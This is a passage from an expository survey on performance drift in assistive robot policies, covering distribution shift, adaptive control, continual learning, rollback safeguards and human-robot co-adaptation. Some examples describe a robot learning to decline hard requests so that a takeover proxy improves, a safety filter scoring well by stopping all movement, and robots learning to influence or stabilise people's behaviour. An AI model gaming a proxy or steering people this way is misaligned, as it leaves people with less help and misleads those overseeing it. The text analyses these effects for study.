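| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's start | Light | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
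| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| *ΔWAM* | 98.2 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 58.4 |

Camera changes degrade performance a lot because the policy has learned to link image positions to arm movements. If someone knocks the camera, the glass appears in a different part of the image and the policy reaches for the wrong place. A wrist camera helps because it moves with the arm and keeps its close-up view of the object. It also helps when the lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time.

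Extra objects on the table made little difference to several of the policies, but moving the target object reduced success considerably. The researchers conclude that the policies had partly memorised the objects' positions. For the home robot, a new vase on the shelf may therefore matter less than moving the glasses to a different cupboard. New wallpaper may also matter little, since changing the background reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success only to 92.4%.

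Some newer policies handle some of these changes much better. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models (2026)* reports that π0.5 loses only 0.8 points when the light changes. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads (2026)* reached 98.3% under changed light and 82.1% with a changed layout. Camera changes remain difficult. Under them, the *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* policy reached 69.7%, the best competitor listed in *ΔWAM* reached about 76%, and the policy proposed in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* fell to 9.8%.

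Replacing a sensor can cause several of these changes within a day. A new camera may sit at a slightly different angle, have a wider field of view and produce noisier images. Added image noise alone lowered π0.5's performance by about ten points.

All these figures come from simulated scenes without people, and the researchers made each change all at once. The figures show how sensitive a policy is to a change of a given size, but not how often such changes happen in a kitchen. *Physical AI* adds that the causes need different remedies: someone has to repair and recalibrate a loose camera mount, while repeated failure on a new kind of object may call for more demonstrations.

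### The person changes too

A person affects both parts of the formula. Their requests, and where they sit when they make them, are part of the situation, and their response to the robot helps determine whether an action succeeds.

The novelty effect is the change in people's behaviour towards a robot as its newness wears off. Pineda and colleagues cite work, including Leite, Martinho and Paiva's 2013 survey *Social robots for long-term interaction*, showing that engagement dips or changes as novelty fades and that people's expectations of the robot may shift. In the first week, the home robot's owner might watch every handover and hold an open palm still. By week six, they might be reading a newspaper with one hand stretched vaguely towards the robot. The policy then has to place the glass in a hand that is lower, partly closed and moving.

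As people gain skill, they can instead raise the success rate of an unchanged policy, for example by learning to put the spectacles where the robot picks them up most easily. This can hide the effects of a worn gripper. In the driving study by Sagheb and colleagues, people changed how they responded to an unchanging method of control within 36 trials.

People also find shortcuts, such as grabbing the glass early or shortening their requests. When LIBERO-Plus reworded the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5%. But the reworded instructions were richer and more complex, whereas someone who has made the same request 200 times may just say "glasses".

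A worse problem could arise when people change what they expect of the robot. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on some tasks without any instruction, which suggests that it was inferring the task from the scene. When they asked policies for a different object in the same scene, success rates fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to reach for the original object. A robot that has fetched someone's spectacles from a side table for two months might bring the spectacles again when the person asks for the book beside them.

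Changes in a person's health can affect how they interact with the robot. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that older adults often have impaired hearing or vision and varying degrees of cognitive decline. A person whose hearing gets worse may miss the robot's warning that it is about to let go of a glass. A person with a new tremor may need the robot to hold the glass for longer.

### RoboCafé: returning customers

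RoboCafé, the coffee robot with the scripted arm, provides some of the few figures on how people behaved on return visits. Language models produced most of its conversation. The study did not use a drift detector.

Pineda and colleagues ran the robot on weekdays for three weeks and excluded three days because of set-up errors. Over the remaining 12 days, the robot took 148 orders. It answered at least one utterance in 84% of first visits but only 50% of return visits, which is consistent with the fall in the median described earlier.

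The researchers also changed how the robot talked, which may explain some or all of what looks like a strong novelty effect. On six days it made small talk and replied to anything said while it could see a face. On the other six it was terse and replied only to greetings, questions about the order and speech clearly directed at it. All the talkative days were in the first two weeks. The median was 13.5 orders on talkative days and 8 on terse days, but the study can't separate the effect of the robot's manner from that of the passing weeks.

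The robot's poor recognition of returning customers may also have discouraged conversation. It identified them only by the email address they typed, so it missed anyone who typed a new or misspelt one. One regular came on 12 days and typed different gibberish each time, so the robot always greeted them as a newcomer.

Another customer turned off the robot's speaker shortly after ordering on two days in the third week. On the second day, they first told the robot to stop speaking. The software kept generating replies and logging them as spoken, although nobody could hear them, so a count of the robot's utterances would have shown no change in its behaviour.

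### When the users change but no individual does

A change in who uses a robot can look like drift even if each person behaves as before. At RoboCafé, the robot answered at least one utterance in 65% of orders from people on their own and 87% of orders from people with companions. Suppose people with companions placed 70% of the orders in one week and 20% in a later week. If the two rates stayed the same, the overall rate would fall from about 80% to 69%. An engineer looking only at the overall rate might conclude that people were getting bored.

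The difference between first and return visits has the same weakness. Three customers made 22 of the 40 return visits but less than 3% of the first visits. If those three were quiet from the beginning, the average for return visits would be low even if nobody had lost interest. Comparing each regular's later visits with their own first visit would avoid this problem, but it would not remove the effect of the terse third week.

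A change in who uses the robot is covariate shift, with the user's identity treated as part of the situation in the formula. It can happen in a private home when a grandchild comes to stay and starts asking for toys. It is routine in care homes because, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out, staff rotate and work differently on different shifts.

### How each cause looks over time

A knocked camera or replaced sensor usually causes a sudden drop in performance that lasts until someone fixes the problem. Moving the glasses to another cupboard has the same effect, as does an injury that limits how far the person can reach. Performance in the weeks beforehand does not predict the drop.

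Gradual wear may cause a sudden drop in success. Suppose the home robot's pads start with a friction coefficient of 0.80 and lose 0.03 a week. They reach the 0.49 in *ROBOGATE* after about ten weeks. For much of that time the robot might still hold the glasses firmly enough, so its success rate could stay near 90% and then fall within two or three weeks. New pads would bring the rate back up in a day.

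The novelty effect is also gradual, but it should be strongest early on and then level off, whereas health may keep declining for years. Most of the novelty effect may therefore fall within the four-week reference period, in which case the reference is based on a person who is still getting used to the robot.

Other changes are cyclical. Motors heat up during a busy afternoon and cool overnight, and staff shifts repeat every week or two. A robot with a heat problem could fail every afternoon but pass every test an engineer runs in the morning. Daylight changes over the day and the year, so a reference period in June contains few of the dark afternoons that the robot will work through in December.

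These patterns affect which baseline a detector should use. Comparing each week with the one before should reveal a sudden change, such as a knocked camera, but can miss a decline of two points a week. Comparing each week with a fixed reference period can reveal the slow decline. However, if that period was in June, the detector may also raise an alarm every winter, even if the robot is no worse in the dark than when it arrived.

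## How a policy that keeps learning drifts

If the hypothetical home robot fails more often on dark winter afternoons, its maker could retrain the policy on episodes recorded after dark. An updating policy can correct for changes that a frozen one cannot. But every update can also cause unwanted changes in behaviour, and its training data come from a home where the robot itself has been acting.

### Parameter drift and bursting

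Engineers met this problem long before large neural networks, in adaptive control, where a controller adjusts a few parameters while it runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give a standard update rule. The controller predicts a measurement as ŷₖ = φₖ₋₁ᵀθₖ₋₁, where θ holds its parameter estimates and φ its inputs. It then corrects the estimates in proportion to the error:

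θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − (γ / rₖ₋₁) φₖ₋₁ (ŷₖ − yₖ).

Here yₖ is the actual measurement and γ sets the step size. In one common version r is 1 + φᵀφ, which keeps large inputs from causing large jumps.

Suppose the home robot uses this rule to learn how hard to grip. The force needed, in newtons, is θ₁ + θ₂w, where w is the object's weight in hundreds of grams. The true values are 2 and 1.5, so a 200-gram glass needs 5 N. If the owner only asks for that glass, the data determine only the sum θ₁ + 2θ₂. The values 4.5 and 0.25 also give 5 N for the glass, but for a one-kilogram jug they give 7 N instead of the 17 N it needs.

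Sensor noise alone can move the robot from the right pair towards the wrong one. Suppose the weight readings have noise with a standard deviation of 20 grams, and the robot makes 50 updates a day with γ = 0.5. A reading that is too high makes the predicted force too high, so the rule lowers both estimates, θ₂ by slightly more than usual. A reading that is too low raises both, θ₂ by slightly less than usual. So θ₂ slowly shrinks, and θ₁ grows to keep the prediction for the glass correct. After eight weeks, the expected values are about 4.5 for θ₁ and 0.2 for θ₂. The robot has held the glass with close to 5 N all along, so counting dropped glasses would not reveal a problem. But if a guest then asks for the jug, which is heavier, the predicted force will be too low.

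The missing ingredient is persistent excitation, meaning input varied enough to reveal every parameter. Annaswamy and Fradkov define it by the condition

∫ₜᵗ⁺ᵀ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI for every time t,

for some window length T and some α greater than zero. Every window of that length must therefore contain a minimum amount of information about every combination of parameters. The condition makes the estimates converge to their true values, but a controller can track its target well without it. *Decentralized Adaptive Control for Collaborative Manipulation of Rigid Bodies* (2020) gives a robotic example: several robots move an object together with a tracking error that goes to zero, although their parameter estimates may never become correct. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a learning controller has learned the right thing.

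In a fast feedback loop, the estimates can drift until the loop becomes unstable and the arm starts to shake. The shaking provides varied input, so the rule corrects the estimates, the arm stops shaking, and the drift begins again. Engineers call this cycle bursting. In a 1985 paper in *Automatica*, Brian Anderson connected it with the lack of persistent excitation.

In the same year, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published a related objection in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, having circulated it in a 1983 MIT report. Adaptive controllers rely on a simplified model, which may omit details such as the slight flexing of an arm. Rohrs and colleagues showed that certain oscillating commands, or a persistent disturbance in the measured output, could drive up the controller's gain until the controller excited the omitted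 dynamics and the system became unstable. The journal's editor noted that the paper had "spurred much discussion" for years.

Control engineers have several remedies, and each gives something up:

- A dead zone stops the updates whenever the error is small. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) writes it as a rule that sets the rate of change to zero below a threshold. A threshold of 1 N would block nearly all the noise-driven updates in the example, but the robot would also ignore a genuine error of 0.8 N.
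- Leakage pulls the estimates continually towards a chosen value, often zero. According to *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), this leaves a lasting error whose size depends on the unknown parameters. It doesn't rule out bursting either: *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (2025) cites a paper by Hsu and Costa on bursting in systems with leakage.
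- Projection keeps the estimates within fixed limits. If θ₂ could not fall below 1, the robot would grip the jug with about 13 N instead of 7. Someone has to know sensible limits in advance. *A Note on Data-Driven Control for SISO Feedback Linearizable Systems* (2019) uses projection because, with noisy measurements, nothing else in its method guarantees that the estimates stay bounded.

Later work has improved on these methods. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a form of projection to address omitted dynamics in linear systems whose full state is measurable. *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients* (2025) found no parameter drift with a newer dead-zone design in simulations where the disturbance never stopped.

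All this evidence concerns controllers with a handful of parameters and known equations. A VLA has billions of parameters, and a household supplies a narrow range of episodes, so many parameter settings should fit the data equally well. A VLA can probably drift in the same hidden way, but the theorems and remedies are not guaranteed to apply to it.

### Training on data the robot has altered

A robot that learns in a home also changes its own training data by acting there. Suppose it notices that its owner carries a bowl to the table at eight every morning, and starts putting the bowl there at half past seven. The log now records the robot moving the bowl instead of the owner. If the robot once puts the bowl in the sink by mistake, the log also includes that move and the owner's trip to fetch it back. The next version of the policy is trained on the robot's actions, including its mistakes,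 together with the owner's responses to them.

In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) measured the effect in three simulated households over several weeks. Their robots moved objects without being asked, and the researchers retrained each model every five days on all past data, including the robot's actions. One simulated user followed a script and fetched misplaced objects from wherever the robot had left them. Another used a language model to decide whether to accept an unexpected move, undo it or take the object somewhere else.

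Two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, had F1 scores of 0.634 and 0.677 on recorded data. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of the robot's moves that were right with the share of useful moves it made. Once the robots' actions could change the household, the scores fell to 0.264 and 0.296 with the scripted user, and to 0.216 and 0.002 with the language-model user. STREAK then caused so many extra moves that it added a net 1.6 times or so the user's normal workload.

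Two kinds of drift contribute to such results. The robot's actions create unfamiliar situations during use, and they also change the data for its next round of training. To separate the two, Patel and Chernova ran versions that only watched until the final five days, so they trained on data without robot actions and faced the effects of their own actions only during the test. The table compares them with the regularly retrained versions, using the scripted user. "Saved" is the percentage of the user's normal actions that the robot made unnecessary, minus any it added. "Perturbed" is the percentage that the user had to do differently because of a robot mistake. GAP is Patel and Chernova's method, and the ± figures are standard deviations across households.

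| Method | Drift during | Saved | Perturbed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | Test only | 24.2 ± 5.4 | 10.8 ± 3.0 | 0.345 ± 0.071 |
| SLaTe-PRO | Training and test | 16.6 ± 3.0 | 11.8 ± 1.4 | 0.264 ± 0.043 |
| STREAK | Test only | 0.4 ± 0.6 | 66.3 ± 57.4 | 0.009 ± 0.015 |
| STREAK | Training and test | 20.3 ± 7.3 | 48.3 ± 19.0 | 0.296 ± 0.105 |
| GAP | Test only | 36.1 ± 1.8 | 16.0 ± 0.7 | 0.496 ± 0.022 |
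| GAP | Training and test | 30.8 ± 1.8 | 10.1 ± 0.8 | 0.452 ± 0.024 |

Training on altered data lowered the share of actions saved by 7.6 percentage points for SLaTe-PRO and 5.3 for GAP. Part of this gap may exist because the watching versions had seen nearly the whole period before they first acted. Training on altered data also made GAP disrupt the user less. STREAK improved on every measure, though its results varied enormously between households. Patel and Chernova attribute the improvement to its continual-learning method, which limits how much the model changes between rounds.

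Deleting the robot's mistakes from the training data, an obvious fix, made the results worse when Patel and Chernova tried it. They kept only the user's actions and the robot actions that the user accepted, and saved actions fell by 14.3 points while perturbed actions rose by 19.1. They attribute this to the cleaned data looking less like the household where the robot would work, because its mistakes still happened there.

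The paper also models how mistakes compound between rounds. In the model, the robot starts with a chance ε₀ of making an error at each step, and every error raises that chance by k because it leaves the home in a less familiar state. After (1 − ε₀)/k errors, the robot errs at every step. With ε₀ = 0.1 and k = 0.01, this takes 90 errors, which occur within about 1,350 steps with at least 95% probability. The model is pessimistic because it assumes that nobody ever undoes the effects of an error.

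These experiments used only simulated users, whose goals stayed the same throughout. A real owner's goals might change because of the robot's help. For example, an owner who no longer had to fetch the bowl might start cooking a different breakfast.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

Training on new episodes can change parameters that an old skill depends on and make the robot worse at that skill. Researchers call a severe loss catastrophic forgetting. If the owner asks only for drinking glasses for two months and the robot trains only on those episodes, it may get worse at fetching spectacles. Its measured success rate will not fall until someone asks for spectacles again.

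A network can also lose plasticity, meaning that it becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained standard networks on long sequences of tasks and found that they eventually learned no better than shallow networks. They remedied this by repeatedly resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values. A robot with this problem might still perform its old tasks well but fail to adjust to a new gripper.

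More recent evidence that learned behaviour can decay comes from *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which reports on several methods trained for 20 rounds on a simulated task in which two arms put a peg in a hole. The share of episodes that made no progress at all rose from 29% in the early rounds to 87% in the late ones with SkiMo, a published method that learns a set of skills, and from 28% to 68% with a single policy that kept learning by ordinary reinforcement learning. These policies lost an approach to the peg that they had already learned. The figures don't show whether the cause was forgetting, lost plasticity or unstable training, and they come from only two runs per method.

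One defence against forgetting is to give each skill its own parameters, so that training one skill cannot overwrite another. Qin and colleagues built a system of separate skill modules under a fixed planner. According to its documentation, each of the four modules handled one phase of the task, such as reaching or grasping. When the researchers read their own code, they found that every module had trained on the whole task and that the system switched between modules on a timer.

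They then compared this arrangement with a single policy that received the same total amount of training, using four seeds (independent runs with different random numbers) for each. They measured retention, which here means the share of episodes that still had the peg in the hole at the end, among those that got it in, not memory of old skills. Retention averaged 73.4% for the single policy and 2.3% for the rotating modules. It was 11.9% for a version with a learned dispatcher, which chose the module from the current state.

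Every run of the single policy beat every run of both alternatives. The p-value for each comparison was 0.029, the smallest possible with four runs per method, or 0.057 after correction for two comparisons. An additional experiment gives better evidence of the cause. When the researchers let the module that had inserted the peg keep control until the end of the episode, retention rose from 6.9% to 57.1%. The modules' parameters were the same in both conditions, so the handovers caused most of the loss.

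Separate modules protect skills from being overwritten, but a badly timed handover between modules can undo a finished task. Qin and colleagues limit their conclusion to this arrangement, one simulated task and one learning algorithm. They did not test modules that had actually trained on separate phases.

### Proxy measures and outdated estimates

A robot cannot directly measure how much it helps someone, so it has to learn from a proxy it can record, such as how often a person takes over control or how long they spend talking. The museum guide robot in *Learning on the Job*, for instance, learned from visitors' engagement.

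Suppose the maker trains the home robot to avoid takeovers. In a typical week, the robot completes 29 of the owner's 30 easy requests and half of the five hard ones, so it delivers 31.5 objects on average, with 3.5 takeovers. If it learns to decline the hard requests, and the log does not count a declined request as an episode, takeovers fall to one a week. The proxy improves, but the owner gets less help because deliveries fall to 29.

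Qin and colleagues had the same problem when they evaluated a safety filter, but it came from how they scored the filter, not from what a policy had learned. They counted the rule violations that the filter prevented, and on five one-armed tasks it prevented 98% to 100% of them. It did so by replacing almost every action with no movement, and the robot completed none of the six tasks with the filter on. Success was also close to zero without the filter, because most of these tests used untrained policies, but the violation count would have looked just as good if the filter had stopped a competent robot from moving.

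An estimate can also go out of date because the robot stops testing it. While the owner's shoulder is injured, the robot learns that high handovers fail. If it then always hands things over low, it will never collect evidence that the shoulder has healed. As with the single glass, the robot's data isn't varied enough. GAP addresses this by multiplying the weight of past acceptances and rejections by 0.9 each day. A rejection counts for about 48% of its original weight after a week and 5% after four weeks, so the robot eventually tries again. But an owner who permanently dislikes an action will have to reject it repeatedly.

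### Updating in rounds

Systems that retrain in rounds have to keep errors from building up from one round to the next. In Sirius-Fleet, a 2024 system by Liu and colleagues, people correct a robot when a monitor predicts trouble, and their corrections help train the next version. The monitor's criteria adapt as the policy improves, so that it requests help less often. Fewer requests could therefore mean a better policy or a less sensitive monitor, and distinguishing the two requires a separate count of failures.

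The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained π*0.6 (2025), a vision-language-action model, on its own attempts and on human corrections. The company started each round of training from the original pre-trained model instead of the previous round's version, and reports that this helped to avoid drift. Bad parameters therefore do not carry over from one round to the next, although bad data still can.

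Pooling data across homes, as *Learning While Deploying* does, creates a different risk, which is that an update can improve the average while making one owner's robot much worse. If an update raises success by two percentage points in 95 homes and lowers it by 30 in one, the maker would see the average across all 96 rise by about 1.7 points.

Not all systems test new policies before release. Qin and colleagues describe two recent systems, ENPIRE and REVOLVE, that repeatedly retrain policies on real robots but report neither an acceptance test for new versions nor a way to restore old ones. A third, AgenticRobotics, tests new versions during development but reports no way to withdraw one after release.

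### Safeguards and their limits

One safeguard makes change itself costly during training. Instead of maximising expected performance J(π) alone, the maker maximises

J(π) − β D(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is a reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₐ π(a | s) log[π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)], averaged over situations.

If the home robot changes from approaching on the left 90% of the time to 50%, the divergence is about 0.51. With β = 0.1, this change is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate by more than 5.1 percentage points. But if π_ref is always the previous version, the robot can make the same change in four steps of ten percentage points, and the divergences add up to only 0.12. A penalty against the previous version therefore limits sudden changes but does little to prevent slow drift. Keeping the original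 policy as the reference limits the total change, much as leakage does, but makes it harder for the robot to adapt to a person whose needs have really changed.

Replay mixes old episodes into each new round of training, so the robot keeps practising with the spectacles while it learns about glasses. This helps prevent forgetting as long as the old episodes still show the right behaviour. After the shoulder injury, replaying high handovers would teach the robot the wrong behaviour. GAP gives recent data more weight for this reason, and at each retraining it chooses the weighting that best predicts the newest observations.

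An acceptance test compares a new version with the current one before release. Qin and colleagues tried this on the peg task by deliberately damaging 12 new versions with random noise, three in each of four runs. Their test ran both versions for 30 episodes and accepted the new one if its average reward was no more than 10% lower. It rejected all 12, as expected, because the researchers had chosen noise strong enough to lower the reward by well over 10%. The test also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions (0%, 0%, 40% and 50% in the four runs). Some of those may really have been worse, since ordinary training can also go wrong.

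Such a test is slow on a real robot. The home robot would need 12 days to run sixty episodes at five a day, so the maker would probably run them on test robots, away from this owner and kitchen.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the policy after a bad one is already in use. Qin and colleagues' rule triggered a rollback when performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught nine of 12 damaged versions and raised no false alarms, but it missed all three in one run because their effects stayed below the threshold. Without either safeguard, the damaged versions reduced reward by an average of 14.5%, and about one more round of training repaired 11 of the 12.

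A policy that declines gradually can pass both checks. If every version is 5% worse than the one before, each passes an acceptance test with a 10% tolerance. Each is also only about 10% below the median of the previous three, which is too small a drop to trigger the rollback rule. After ten versions, the robot has lost 40% of its performance. The maker therefore needs to compare new versions with a fixed early version as well as the latest one.

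Qin and colleagues point out that an old version may also no longer suit the home, because the surroundings may have changed since it was trained. The owner may have learned new habits too. Restoring the old parameters also leaves the bad version's actions in the training data. Given Patel and Chernova's result, deleting those actions could make matters worse, so labeling every episode with the version that produced it seems better. Other records need resetting as well. Qin and colleagues' system could keep comparing a module with the score of a version that had already been replaced.

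### Whether to freeze the policy

The best argument for freezing a policy is that the test evidence and what the owner has learned about the robot both stay valid. If the robot starts behaving differently, an engineer can rule out the policy and look at the gripper, the cameras and the household. Zhou and colleagues' robot stations showed that a frozen policy can perform about as well after two months as at the start, if people look after the equipment.

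The best argument for continued learning is that a home changes even when the policy doesn't. After a joint error, for example, Zhang and colleagues' frozen policy kept repeating the same mistakes. Patel and Chernova found that the robot's own presence also changes the home. STREAK did very badly when its training data covered only life without a robot, and much better when the data included the effects of its actions.

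However, some changes don't require new learning. Recalibrating a joint or replacing worn pads restores the conditions the policy was trained for, without the risks of an update. Learning is more useful for changes that nobody can or should reverse, such as an owner's new routine or reduced reach.

For a robot in a private home, the sensible default is probably to freeze the policy between tested releases, except for the few settings the maker allows to adapt within limits. The evidence for this compromise is indirect because the experiments on acceptance tests, rollback and altered data all ran in simulation, without a person who might notice a change before the software detected it.

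## How the person and the robot change each other

A person who notices that a robot has changed will usually adjust to it, and an updating policy will then learn from the adjusted behaviour. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (2021) calls this co-adaptation, meaning that at least two parties change their behaviour or mental models at the same time while they work together. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed 77 reports in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* and note that researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. Here, co-adaptation requires both sides to change, so a person getting used to a frozen policy does not count.

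### Two learners correcting one error

Suppose the home robot stops 60 cm from its owner's chair. The owner reaches forward h centimetres and the robot extends its arm r centimetres, which leaves a gap of e = 60 − h − r. A negative gap means that they have both come too far. After each session, the owner corrects a share α of the gap and the robot a share β:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + αeₖ and rₖ₊₁ = rₖ + βeₖ.

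The next gap is therefore

eₖ₊₁ = (1 − α − β)eₖ.

The gap shrinks towards zero if α + β is between 0 and 2. If the sum is greater than 1, the gap changes sign every session, because the two corrections together overshoot.

With α = β = 0.6, a gap of 10 cm becomes −2 cm, then 0.4 cm, and soon disappears. With α = β = 1.1, it becomes −12 cm, then 14.4 cm, then −17.3 cm, and keeps growing. Yet either learner would close the gap if the other did not adapt. For example, a robot that corrects 110% of the gap while the owner stays still reduces 10 cm to −1 cm and then to 0.1 cm. Testing this robot with a person who never adapts would therefore not reveal the problem.

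Delay makes the problem worse. If both sides respond to the gap from one session earlier, perhaps because the maker retrains the policy overnight and the owner is slow to notice, α + β has to stay below 1 for the pair to converge, so the pair with α = β = 0.6 also diverges. The simplest remedy is for one side to learn slowly, and the maker controls only the robot's rate.

### The division of work can wander

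Multiplying the owner's update by β and the robot's by α, and subtracting one from the other, makes the gap cancel out:

βhₖ₊₁ − αrₖ₊₁ = βhₖ − αrₖ.

So βh − αr stays the same over any number of sessions. The corrections move the sum of the two reaches towards 60 cm, but nothing moves the division of work towards any particular value. The glass arrives whether the owner reaches 25 cm and the robot 35 cm, or the owner reaches 50 cm and the robot 10 cm.

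Slow learning by the robot keeps the pair stable, but it also leaves the person to make most of the adjustment when something changes. Suppose the owner adapts quickly (α = 0.6), the robot adapts slowly (β = 0.1), and a loose joint shortens the robot's reach by 7 cm. Once they have closed the gap, the owner is reaching 6 cm further and the robot has recovered only 1 cm.

Noise can shift the division even when nothing is faulty. If the owner and the robot misjudge the gap independently, βh − αr takes a small random step after every session. With α = β = 0.6 and misjudgements with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the standard deviation of the gap stays at about 0.9 cm, but that of the difference between the owner's reach and the robot's grows to about 6 cm after 56 daily sessions and 13 cm after 224. A success rate cannot detect this behaviour drift. It has the same cause as the hidden drift in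 the grip-force example, where the data determined a sum but not its parts.

This model leaves out people's limits. If the owner also shifts a little towards a comfortable reach after each session, and the robot has no preference of its own, the owner ends up reaching only as far as is comfortable and the robot covers the rest. An owner who is too polite or too frail to resist the robot has less protection against drift.

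### Estimating whether a person will adapt

The two-learner model treats the person's rate of learning as a known constant. Researchers have built robots that estimate how a person responds to them and plan accordingly.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, represent a person's adaptability as a single probability, called p here. A person and a robot carry a table out of a room, and each prefers a different way of turning it. When they disagree, the person switches to the robot's way with probability p and otherwise keeps to their own. The researchers call the model bounded-memory because in it the person infers the robot's plan from only the last few steps.

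The robot begins by treating 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely values of p, the probability that the person will switch to the robot's plan. Its average estimate of p falls from 0.5 to 0.25 after the person refuses once to switch, and to about 0.17 after a second refusal. These figures ignore the model's small allowance for random actions. The robot keeps to its own plan while the person seems likely to follow, and gives way otherwise.

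In an online test of this, 69 people clicked buttons and watched videos of the table turning. All of them initially preferred the way that was worse for the robot. With the adaptive robot, 57% ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 26% with a robot that had learned the person's preference by swapping roles. People also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that never gave way, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

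In a pilot with 30 people, the person and the robot switched plans back and forth in 23% of the samples, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other on a narrow street. This is close to the two-learner model with α = β = 1, where the error changes sign forever. The robot used a model in which people remember only one step, so when a person returned to their original plan, it wrongly inferred that the person was willing to adapt. The main experiments used a memory of three steps, which let the robot recognise such a return.

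Repetition changed people's behaviour less than the researchers expected. Among 43 people who did four trials, 47% followed the robot's plan in the first half and 53% in the second, not a significant difference. People who had insisted on their own way trusted the robot more afterwards, but only 13% of them switched. In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Of those who had insisted the first time, 79% insisted again, and some said they knew the robot would eventually move. The robot seems to have taught them to insist by giving way. However, behaviour in the first task only weakly predicted behaviour in the second, and all of this happened within a few short trials on a screen.

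### Learning a partner's strategy

The bounded-memory model needs a list of possible plans in advance. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, let the robot work out its own description of the partner. They assume that the partner follows one strategy, zᵢ, throughout interaction i and then changes it according to

zᵢ₊₁ ~ f(· | zᵢ, τᵢ),

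where τᵢ is what the robot experienced in interaction i. The robot never observes z. It trains one network to compress the last interaction into a few numbers, and another to predict from those numbers what will happen in the next interaction. If the predictions are good, the numbers must contain something useful about the partner's strategy. The policy then takes them as an extra input.

The method, called LILI, optimises reward over many interactions, so it can learn to influence its partner without being explicitly told to. In air hockey between two robot arms, the opponent always aimed away from where the learner had last blocked. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for a standard method without a model of the opponent. The learner also received a bonus for blocking shots on the left, and its movements led the opponent to shoot left 41% of the time.

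This version did not work with people because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed against their less precise shots. Xie and colleagues instead tested a version that optimised only the current interaction, so its training did not reward influencing them. Against one expert, that version blocked 29 of 40 shots, while the standard method blocked 18.

In another simulation, more relevant to weeks of contact, the researchers made the partner's strategy depend on a longer history and gave the robot the same history to learn from. LILI's average final reward fell from −0.72, when only the last interaction mattered, to −4.49 when the last 11 did. The standard method scored −5.16. Xie and colleagues expect people to rely on short histories, which is plausible for hockey shots. But an owner who stopped asking for the jug after a spill three weeks ago is relying on an event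 more than 100 episodes back.

People may also change how they adapt. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) allows for this with RILI, a method that estimates both the partner's strategy and the rule that currently governs how that strategy changes. In one simulation, the rule had a 1% chance of changing after each of 30,000 interactions, so the robot met about 300 different partners. RILI performed almost as well as a robot that knew the partner's strategy, whereas LILI did no better than the method without a partner model. With its policy frozen, RILI still coordinated with the first five partners when they returned.

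The researchers also ran two studies with people. In the first, 22 people played tag by clicking on a circle to choose where to hide. The virtual robot started with no experience and kept learning from one player to the next, over 15,000 rounds in total. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI. In the second, 11 men chose blocks for a tower while a real robot arm tried to reach for the same ones. The researchers first trained the robot on 10,000 interactions with simulated partners. Within 30 interactions, RILI matched more blocks than LILI for 10 of the 11 men. But the researchers had asked the men to keep to one pattern of choosing throughout, so the study mainly shows that the robot could adapt to different people and provides less evidence about people who change.

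Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, take a different approach. Instead of keeping up with a changing partner, their robot tries to stop the partner from changing. It maximises

(1 − w)R_task − w d(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁),

where R_task rewards the task, d is the distance between the partner's last two estimated strategies, and w sets how much stability matters. In a simulated task based on serving food, the partner kept the same target if the robot lifted its arm out of the way at the end, and the robot learned to do so. In simulated driving, theirs was the only method without direct knowledge of the other driver's strategy that learned to avoid every collision. The researchers tested seven tasks in simulation, with no human participants, and write that how to stabilise people's behaviour needs further work.

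The amount of human contact in these experiments is small:

| Work | People | Contact per person |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolaidis and colleagues, main study | 69, online | Two or three trials |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues, repeated trials | 43, online | Four trials |
| Xie and colleagues | 1 | 40 shots per method, after 10 minutes' practice |
| Wang and colleagues | None | None |
| Parekh and Losey, tag | 22 | About 680 rounds per method, on average |
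| Parekh and Losey, towers | 11 | 30 choices per method, in under 20 minutes |

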